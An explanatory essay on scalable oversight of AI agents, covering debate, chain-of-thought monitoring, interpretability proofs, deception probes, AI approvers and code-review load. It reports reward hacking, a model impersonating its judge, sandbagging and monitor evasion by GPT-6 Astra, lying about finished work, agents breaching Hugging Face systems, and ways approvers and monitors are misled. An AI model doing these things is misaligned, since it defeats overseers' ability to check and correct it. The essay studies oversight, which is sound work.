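People can be swayed by style as well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about who was guilty in a detective story with a known solution. In most of the 68 debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, by adding length, jargon or logical fallacies, or by anchoring the judge to an early piece of information. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to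 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. There were too few data to confirm an effect for any one technique. The researchers kept only speeches that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so typical speeches may have less effect, although a system trained to win debates would also tend to keep whatever sways its judge.

Judges also have to check what a critic says. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming or logic problems, another copy of it criticise the answer, and a weaker model judge whether the answer was correct. In three of the five pairs of stronger and weaker models they tried, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that counts right and wrong answers equally, and reduced false approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two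 pairs, adding the critic made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

These experiments used models without further training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answers correct. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. By the time training was 60 per cent complete, nearly all of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. In debate training,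 where a critic trained alongside the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy held up. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 per cent without it and 77.3 per cent for a model trained with the answer key.

Kenton and colleagues also had to penalise critiques that exceeded a limit of between 50 and 150 words, because without a limit the critic won almost every debate by writing more. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the first model reply to the critic fixed much of this problem, but made no difference with the stronger judge.

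None of these experiments measured how much a judge had to read. Carro and colleagues' judges saw up to 600 words of debate. Liu and colleagues' participants had to spend a minimum time on each of six speeches and mark it as read before they could vote. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment received the whole exchange, and the word limits were meant to stop the critic from winning by length. Elasky and colleagues came closest. They found that judges did about as well with only the answer and one critique as with two further rounds of argument. But nobody compared the verdicts of judges who could open only the disputed passage with those of people who had read everything.

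The experiments also used questions with known answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) instead describes debates on subjective questions, for which the researchers could not calculate the judges' accuracy. The two managers who disagree about the stricter fraud filter also face a subjective question. They might learn from a debate which customers the filter would turn away, but there could be no answer key for checking whether the judge was right to approve it.

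## What the system's reasoning and internals add to the overseer's evidence

In a debate about the retry rule, a critic that doesn't know about the bank that treats a second attempt as a second charge can't mention it. If only the agent that wrote the rule has read the old incident log, the critic and the judge could study the code for a week without finding the problem. Debate alone therefore doesn't solve the informed oversight problem.

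Christiano's original example was plagiarism. An overseer asks an AI for an original picture and rewards the AI if she likes the result. The AI, which has seen millions of pictures, submits a close copy of an obscure one. To discover this from the picture alone, she would have to compare it with every picture the AI has seen, whereas the AI needs only a record of which one it copied.

*Informed oversight* gives a cleaner version with strings of bits and a one-way function, which is easy to compute but which nobody knows how to reverse. SHA-256, for instance, turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Suppose the overseer wants a string that this function produces from an input beginning with 111. She can't recognise such a string by looking at it, but the agent can show her the input as a certificate, like the prime factor of the number on the padlock, and she can confirm it with one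 calculation.

Now suppose she wants a string that does *not* come from any short input beginning with 111. An honest agent tosses a coin 256 times and submits the results. A dishonest one writes 111 followed by 128 random bits, applies the function and submits the output. The two strings look alike. The honest agent's string is almost certainly acceptable, because at most one in 2¹²⁸ of all 256-bit strings comes from an input of that length, but to confirm this she would have to try 2¹²⁸ inputs, even if she were cleverer than the agent. At a trillion a second, that would take about ten billion billion years. The hidden input would prove that the dishonest agent's string is unacceptable, but only that agent has it. The honest agent has no short proof that its string is acceptable.

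In this case, she could toss the coins herself. *Informed oversight* describes a similar remedy, in which the agent must generate its string in a provably random way, but suggests that this probably would not extend to very different problems. A more general remedy is to let her see how the agent arrived at its answer. She would then need to understand the agent well enough to recognise a hidden input or a remembered picture.

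### Three levels of access

At the first level of access, the engineer reviewing the retry rule sees only what the agent did. In monitoring research, this usually includes the agent's final answer and its tool calls, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran. She might learn that the agent opened the incident log, but not what it concluded from the log.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. At the second level, she can read this too. If it contains the sentence "One bank may charge twice, but the tests won't show it", she has the fact she needs.

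The third level is the model's internal activity. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes. That makes 655,360 numbers per token, or about 6.6 billion for a 10,000-token task. These numbers contain whatever the model used to choose its action, but nobody can read them directly. An overseer needs a method that reduces them to something she can understand, and she has to trust that method.

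Written reasoning needs less translation than a model's internals. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons why it might contain information that a model's answers omit. Developers train the answers to be helpful and harmless but try not to punish what the model writes in its reasoning, and training favours reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer. If a harmful plan is too complicated to carry out without writing it down, some of it should therefore appear in the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise says that whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the reasoning has to contain the incriminating steps. A simple lie may not require any reasoning, so the text may contain no sign of it.

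The reasoning text can help an overseer without describing everything the model computed. An engineer checking whether the agent expected double charges, for example, doesn't need to know how it chose its variable names. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness, which is how well the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, from monitorability, which is how well a reader can use the text to predict something about the model's behaviour.

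### Measuring the value of written reasoning

People usually have a monitor, often another language model, read the reasoning and flag suspicious cases. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested such a monitor on a coding model that had learned during training to pass tests without doing the work. The monitor caught 60 per cent of these cases when it saw only the model's actions and 95 per cent when it could also read the reasoning.

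That experiment covered one kind of cheating. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, compared monitors across 24 test environments. Some monitors saw only actions and answers, some saw only reasoning, and some saw everything. The score for each was

g-mean² = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of other cases cleared)

A monitor that flags 90 per cent of the cases of misbehaviour and clears 95 per cent of the others scores 0.855. One that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25, and one that never flags anything scores 0. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because, if a model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time, a monitor that never flags anything is 99 per cent accurate.

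Computing the score requires knowing what the model actually did in each case. Some environments use coding tasks that can't be done honestly, so if the model's code passes the tests, it must have cheated. Others use mathematics and physics problems that experts believe can be solved in only a few ways, so if the model gets the right answer, the monitor should find one of those methods in what it reads.

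A third type changes the prompt, for example by adding a hint that the answer to a four-option question is D. Suppose a model that guesses at random chooses D 25 per cent of the time without the hint and 85 per cent with it. The hint raised the rate by 60 points, so it accounts for at least 60/85, or about 71 per cent, of the D answers. Nobody can tell which ones, because the model would sometimes have chosen D anyway. Guan and colleagues therefore give a monitor full marks for detection if it attributes at least 71 per cent of these answers to the hint. They separately penalise it for attributing an answer to the hint when the model saw no hint or didn't choose D.

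Monitors that saw only a model's actions and answers did poorly. Those that saw only its reasoning did much better in almost every setting, and those that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning also made models easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model that reasons briefly, though the smaller one uses more computing power.

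The exceptions fit the idea that a model's reasoning helps monitors most when the model needs that reasoning to misbehave. In one group of tests, the model's tools failed, and to lie it only had to claim that it had finished the job. Monitors missed some of these lies, probably because the model didn't need to plan them. Monitors were also bad at detecting when a model had changed its judgment of a personal dispute to please the user.

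Monitors that scored poorly in the sabotage tests did so mostly because they raised false alarms, not because they missed cases. Some of these alarms were for failed sabotage attempts, which the researchers counted as harmless. An overseer would probably want to know about those attempts, so the low scores partly reflect how the researchers defined misbehaviour.

The overseer can also ask the model about its work afterwards, for example whether it did anything "sketchy". Guan and colleagues found that these questions improved detection, especially when the model had done little reasoning the first time. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's answer and not its new reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since released most of the datasets and the code for the score, so outside researchers can repeat many of the comparisons.

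Some researchers still design monitors that don't read reasoning. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that reading an agent's reasoning helped when the agent stated a hidden side task there that left no trace in its tool calls. But its main monitors saw only actions, so that they would keep working if the reasoning became unavailable or misleading.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

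That precaution looks more sensible since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, the safety document released with it, as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Even monitors that saw everything did significantly worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

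OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is better able to control what its reasoning contains and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes escaped detection in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

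OpenAI stresses that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which somebody instructed the model to evade the monitors. But the decline also appeared in the standard evaluations, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If the flags came from a monitor that relied on reasoning, the drop could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitor missed more. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases. If Astra got 40 flags, it could have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor still catching 80 per cent, or 100 times with the monitor catching only 40 per cent. OpenAI's other alignment tests favour the explanation that Astra misbehaved less.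 But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should take the limits of monitoring into account.

Astra's design may be part of the reason for the decline. Media reports say it is a looped transformer, which passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before writing each word. OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this design, but it would let Astra do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

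*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested small models of this kind. Monitors that saw only the final answers did much worse than those that saw the reasoning, and for one model the gap widened on some tasks as the number of loops increased. In several examples, the answers became shorter and stopped mentioning the clue that had influenced them, while the reasoning still mentioned it. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often this happens, but they do suggest that more looping can make answers less informative before it affects the reasoning.

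*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for a model's reasoning to be useful to a monitor. The model has to write its reasoning down and need it for difficult tasks, people have to be able to read it, and it has to reflect what the model computed. The monitor must then catch harmful behaviour, and catch more of it than it would from actions alone. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some evidence about these conditions, but none covers all five. The companies also use different tests, so nobody can properly compare their models.

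An overseer who loses this evidence could miss harmful actions. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI believes its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from all three companies, had already called this kind of monitoring "fragile" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025).

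### Proving what a small network does

An overseer who can't rely on a model's written reasoning could try to work out the model's procedure from its parameters, the fixed numbers that training produced. This is called mechanistic interpretability. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measured how much work this understanding saves in proving that a network performs well.

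They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Language models are also transformers, but these had only one layer. On average, they gave the right answer for 99.92 per cent of inputs. For each network M, the researchers wanted to prove a statement of the form

accuracy(M) ≥ b

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation, applied to any network of this design, never gives a number higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is the calculation itself, which a computer runs on the particular network to get b. Because the calculation makes up nearly all of the proof, Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the amount of arithmetic in the calculation. An overseer would have to do about as much arithmetic to check the proof.

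The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, which the researchers estimate takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

The shorter proofs use knowledge of how the network works. The network gives each of the four numbers a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. Even if 40 appears with three 39s, it gets 53 per cent of the attention. A second part of the network then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their attention, so the network usually outputs the largest. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four are that small, which happens for 2,401 inputs. The order of the numbers hardly affects the result.

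This makes it possible to check many inputs at once. Suppose the input is 5, 12, 40, 30. The last number needs separate treatment because the network produces its answer from that position. The attention step takes a weighted average, so 5 and 12 together can't push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two could alone. So if the network answers correctly whenever the input ends in 30 and its only numbers are 5, 30 and 40, and whenever the input ends in 30 and its only numbers are 12, 30 and 40, it must also be right about 5, 12, 40, 30.

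The proof therefore needs to cover only the largest number, the last number, one other number and how many times that other number appears. This leaves about 180,000 combinations, and for each one the proof assumes the least favourable order. The calculation also reuses intermediate results, which reduces the work to about 34 million operations, some four million times fewer than trying every input would take.

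The shorter proof guarantees an accuracy of only 95.3 per cent, because an input counts as wrong unless the proof shows that the network's answer is right. About 790,000 inputs count as wrong under this rule, although the average network fails on only about 13,000.

| What the proof does | Estimated operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.9 per cent | 1.1 billion |
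| Checks combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3 per cent | 16,000 |
| Looks at only two numbers at a time, with a correction | 2 million | 70.2 per cent | 8,000 |
| Does the same without the correction | 2 million | 34.9 per cent | 8,000 |

The last column measures how much of the network's behaviour the proof treats as unknown. It counts the numbers you would still need to describe the network completely if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained, which supports the idea that understanding makes them short.

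The correction in the third row used a little extra understanding to double the guarantee for about the same amount of work. Suppose one part of the network adds 0 to the right answer's score when the largest number is low and 10 when it is high, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 10. A proof that takes each part's worst case separately guarantees only 0, because it combines the first part's score for a low number with the second part's score for a high one. The correction moves everything that depends on the largest number into a single part before taking the worst cases.

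The saving in work grows quickly as the list gets longer. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be over a billion billion inputs to try, while the work in the 95.3 per cent proof grows only with the square of the list's length. The researchers also tested their approach on 604 networks trained on lists of other lengths.

### Errors that nobody can explain

The shorter proofs lose accuracy mostly because they simplify the network. For example, a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores determines how much attention each number gets. Multiplying each number in one list of 64 by each number in another gives almost exactly the same table, so a proof can use 128 numbers in place of 4,096, but it has to allow for the difference. Gross and colleagues found that networks whose tables matched this pattern more closely got better guarantees from proofs of the same length.

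The small differences that remain have no known pattern, so a proof must assume that they combine in the most harmful way possible. Suppose a network's output contains 1,000 errors, each of which adds or subtracts 0.01. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and typically total about 0.3. If nobody can prove that they cancel, the proof must allow for a total of 10. Errors can also grow from layer to layer. If each of 80 layers could enlarge an error by 10 per cent, a proof would have to allow for the error growing to about 2,000 times its original size, even if this never happens in practice.

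Gross and colleagues had this problem even with one layer. The table of attention scores is the product of several smaller tables, and simplifying the product as a whole introduced only a small error. But when they simplified each smaller table separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

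More careful ways of bounding errors can strengthen a proof's guarantee. In one proof that simplified two parts of the network, a standard method guaranteed correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. The researchers then used a method that tracks how much the entries in each row of a table differ from one another, because only differences between scores affect the answer. Together with the earlier correction, this method raised the guarantee to 61 per cent of inputs.

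But they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors in a neural network don't build up. If so, large networks may have no short proofs of this kind, even if researchers understand every part that does useful work.

One response is to look for structure in what seems to be noise. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. They found structure that earlier explanations had missed, and used it to write a proof that took about a third as long to check as trying every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, whereas the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to test explanations that researchers have found by other methods. A wrong or incomplete explanation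 leads to a longer proof or a weaker guarantee.

Another response is to stop assuming the worst case. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed in 2022 that an estimate could treat quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection between them. The 1,000 errors would then combine to about 0.3 instead of 10. Gross and colleagues suggest this approach as a possible way forward. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested related methods for estimating how often small language models would produce very rare outputs. Methods that modelled the network's internal activity did better than simple random sampling but worse than methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the output.

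Such an estimate isn't a proof, and it is least reliable when someone has arranged for the errors to add up, as a person who plants a backdoor does. Some backdoors can't be detected even with access to the whole network.

### What this evidence can establish about one action

A compact proof like those of Gross and colleagues concerns a network's average accuracy over a known set of inputs. An overseer approving one action can already see what the network proposed, so she learns nothing new from a proof that it would produce this proposal. She needs to know whether the proposal is acceptable, and nobody has defined "a good retry rule" as precisely as "the largest of four numbers" is defined.

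Even with a precise definition, the answer may depend on facts outside the network. For example, whether customers pay twice depends on how a bank's software treats a second attempt, which the agent's parameters don't determine. Interpretability could at most show what the agent expected to happen. That would solve the part of the informed oversight problem where the agent knows about a danger and the overseer doesn't, but it wouldn't help if the agent were also unaware of the danger because it had never read the log.

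The most practical way to look for such knowledge at present is a probe, a simple formula that turns a model's internal numbers into a score for one property. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. It caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses in their tests when they set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. They still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

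Suppose the probe worked equally well on the 1,300 changes that Stripe accepts from its agents each week, and that one of them was deceptive. The probe would flag about 13 honest changes and probably the deceptive one, so each flagged change would have about a one in 14 chance of being deceptive. For an unflagged change, the chance would fall from one in 1,300 to about one in 26,000 or less. Either result is useful evidence, and the engineer would only have to look more closely at about 14 changes. But an honest mistake wouldn't trigger the probe, and the figures might be much worse for coding agents than for the responses in the tests.

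Combining several kinds of evidence should help, and OpenAI recommends combining reasoning monitors with interpretability. If a reasoning monitor and a probe each missed 5 per cent of bad actions, and their misses were independent, together they would miss one in 400. But they may well miss the same ones. For example, an agent that does something harmful out of habit might neither write about it nor represent it internally as deception.

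A sign of a problem in the agent's reasoning or internals is usually more informative than the absence of one. If the agent's reasoning mentions the bank, the engineer can call the bank and ask, and the bank's answer will settle the matter whether or not the reasoning was faithful. If neither the reasoning nor the probe reveals a problem, she still can't tell whether the agent knew of no danger or her methods failed to detect what it knew. Current interpretability methods can therefore give her reasons to reject an action or investigate it further, but they can't show that the action is safe to approve.

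## What oversight costs in practice

An engineer who gets a warning from a probe or a reasoning monitor still has to spend time investigating it. Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argued that researchers think too much about actions so subtle that nobody could ever understand them. In the case he considers more central, people could understand any one of an AI's actions if they spent long enough on it, but the AI takes far too many actions for them to do this for every one.

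Stripe accepts 1,300 changes from its agents each week. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 650 hours, which is full-time work for about 16 people. Investigating each one for three days might well turn up the bank that charges customers twice, but it would occupy 780 people. No company would pay for that, so somebody has to decide how much checking each action gets, and faults that take longer than that to find will get through.

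Shlegeris also distinguishes checking too little from checking too late. A company can check more actions by hiring more reviewers, but an agent that needs approval to continue still has to wait for each review. He values methods such as debate because they could give an overseer better decisions for the same amount of human time.

### Permission prompts and automatic approvers

Coding agents have mostly left this work to their users, through permission prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or modified a file. OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and whether it can reach the network, and it asks before doing anything outside those limits. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the user can approve a single action or all actions of that type for the session.

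Users approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93 per cent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97 per cent by August 2026. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would approve most of them too. But many users plainly want the prompts to stop. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had approved in advance every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

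Both companies now offer an AI approver instead. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't check actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks them. The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If that decision is to block, it goes over the same information again and reasons before deciding.

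The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages because they might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It withholds the results of earlier actions because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). Without those messages and results, if an agent asks to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. But in Anthropic's tests, the classifier performed worse when it saw the withheld text. A version that saw only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

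Other monitors do better when they read a model's reasoning. Anthropic considers the two approaches complementary because an agent that hides its intentions may still attempt an action that the classifier blocks.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect on users with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. A separate agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. A person reviewing the 720 requests at ten seconds each would have needed two hours.

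The sandbox was responsible for most of this, without evaluating any action individually. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user guide, advises users whose reviewer gets too many mundane requests to adjust the sandbox first, for instance by letting the agent write to a particular scratch folder.

With a sandbox, people decide beforehand when the agent must ask. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) take up Shlegeris's point about scarce attention and study an agent that decides for itself when to ask. At each step the agent either acts or asks, while a person either trusts it or oversees it. She can change the action or shut the agent down only if she is overseeing and the agent has asked. They proved that if the agent's interests and the person's are linked in a certain way, she doesn't lose when the agent gains by acting without asking. In their simulation, the agent learned to ask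 when it came near forbidden squares on a grid. Without that link between their interests, the agent might never ask, and overseeing it would then have no effect.

### How often approvers miss danger

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Early in a session, the testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5 per cent.

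The testers were working on an artificial project, and people may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But the gap between the testers and auto mode is so large that testers two or three times as careful would still have done far worse.

The testers would have added little as a second check. They caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. If their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

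The two companies have also tested their approvers on other actions.

| Approver | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One planted command in each of 1,053 sessions | 86.4 per cent |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The same 1,053 commands | 11 per cent |
| Claude Code's auto mode, earlier version | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17 per cent |
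| Claude Code's auto mode, earlier version | 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere | 5.7 per cent |
| Codex's reviewer | Artificial actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7 per cent |
| Codex's reviewer | Artificial prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7 per cent |

The tests differ too much to show which company has the better approver. The 52 real actions are probably the most informative, but the 17 per cent miss rate is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

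In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Studying the agent's command for longer would not have prevented these errors, because the command doesn't show what the user wanted.

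Anthropic could have caught more overreaching actions by interrupting users more often. The classifier's quick first verdict missed 6.6 per cent of the real overreaching actions, but it also blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. A second look cut these false rejections to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent. At those rates, false rejections would fall from 850 to 40 in every 10,000 ordinary actions. Users might have switched the classifier off if they had to deal with 850.

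Deliberate attacks are a harder test of auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with altered records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, whose miss rate then fell from 12 to 7 per cent. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so the result is evidence more about the models than about the approver.

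Neither company presents its approver as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead Codex's reviewer and warn that the reviewer doesn't protect against a model that hides its aims. Such a model could make its requests look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

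That advice makes sense only if people do better on a few important decisions than the testers did on a long series of prompts. Some evidence suggests that they pay more attention to such decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans for a whole task, compared with 3 per cent of individual commands. A user can compare a plan with what she wanted, while a single command may mean little to her. But some of these rejections are probably requests for a different approach, and the figure doesn't show whether users reject the bad plans and accept the good ones.

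### Code review at twice the volume

Code reviewers normally see a finished change and have more time to judge it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies code review at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026.

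The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer proposed 44.3 changes in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of proposed changes rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to review.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
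|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | About 19 per cent | About 84 per cent |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39 per cent | About 21 per cent |
| Changes that the company merged into its code | 91 per cent | 85 per cent |

Reviewers kept doing careful work. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. Total volume rose 3.1-fold, so the percentages in the table imply that the number of changes no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

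After adjusting for size, changes that the company labelled as AI-authored also took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes by the same developer in the same month. They received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues interpret this as a sign that changes were queuing for scarce human attention.

Even so, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or perhaps human review had never caught many serious faults. These measures may also miss problems, since developers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault, and a rare double charge or a security hole may go unnoticed for months. He and colleagues conclude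 only that quality did not suddenly collapse, and their evidence comes from a single company that was unusually keen on AI.

Review has also become lighter in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Without AI, contributors who did not own the code they were changing waited longer for approval, but with AI, their changes went through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that reviewers in leading open-source AI projects commented less per line of code as output grew, and far less on code from accounts that run many agents.

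### Whether checking must grow with output

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, proposed a model in which twice the output takes twice the human effort. A task consists of E decisions, and the effort H it takes from people is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) E

Here ν is the share of decisions for which the agent can't predict what the person wants, so she has to tell it. The other terms are her effort per decision on checking (c_v), correcting errors (c_c) and dividing the task into pieces (c_d). A better agent reduces these numbers, but her effort stays proportional to output unless all four reach zero.

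Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The important assumption for an overseer is that she must inspect at least a fixed fraction of the agent's output. Liang notes that automated tests and formal proofs can remove this need. Sampling can too, if the overseer only wants to limit the failure rate, because the required sample size doesn't grow with the output.

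But a fixed failure rate produces more failures as output grows. Suppose the overseer wants 95 per cent confidence that agents producing 1,300 changes a week cause less than one failure a week on average. She must check a sample of about 3,900 changes and find no failures. If weekly output rises tenfold, she must check about 39,000. So her effort grows in proportion to output when she wants to limit total failures, as she would if each one could be a disaster.

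More reliable agents can still greatly reduce the amount of checking. In another part of the model, an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, so it completes a task of 100 steps without error only 37 per cent of the time. To keep the chance of an error between checks below 20 per cent, the overseer has to check every 22 steps. At 99.9 per cent reliability, the overseer can check every 223 steps, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes the interval about ten times as long. Liang writes that the need for such checks falls only logarithmically as agents improve, but the formula implies that it falls roughly in proportion to the error rate.

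The model shows how much effort is needed to maintain a standard, but companies may decide not to make that effort. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output per developer doubled, but the amount of careful review per reviewer stayed about the same.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time, which is limited. Some tasks therefore become cheap to automate while remaining too expensive to check, a region they call the "Runaway Risk Zone". A company with a fixed 100 reviewer-hours a week can check 200 changes if each review takes half an hour. That is 15 per cent of 1,300 weekly changes, and it would be less than 8 per cent if output doubled.

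They argue that companies will often find it rational to use unchecked output because other people bear part of the risk. Suppose reviewing a change costs $60, and one change in 1,000 has a fault that would cost the company $20,000 and its customers $80,000. A review that always finds the fault saves the company an average of only $20 per change, so the company skips it. If the customers' losses are included, the review saves an average of $100. Making the company liable for those losses would therefore change its decision. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, similarly argues that individually sensible decisions to delegate without checking can leave everyone worse off.

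The weakest assumption is that verification requires human time. Auto mode caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, with a tiny fraction of the human effort. Catalini and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that AI checkers give false confidence because they share blind spots with the systems they check. This may be true of deliberate deception, which the tests of auto mode hardly covered. But the human testers also missed nearly everything that auto mode missed, so human checks aren't necessarily independent.

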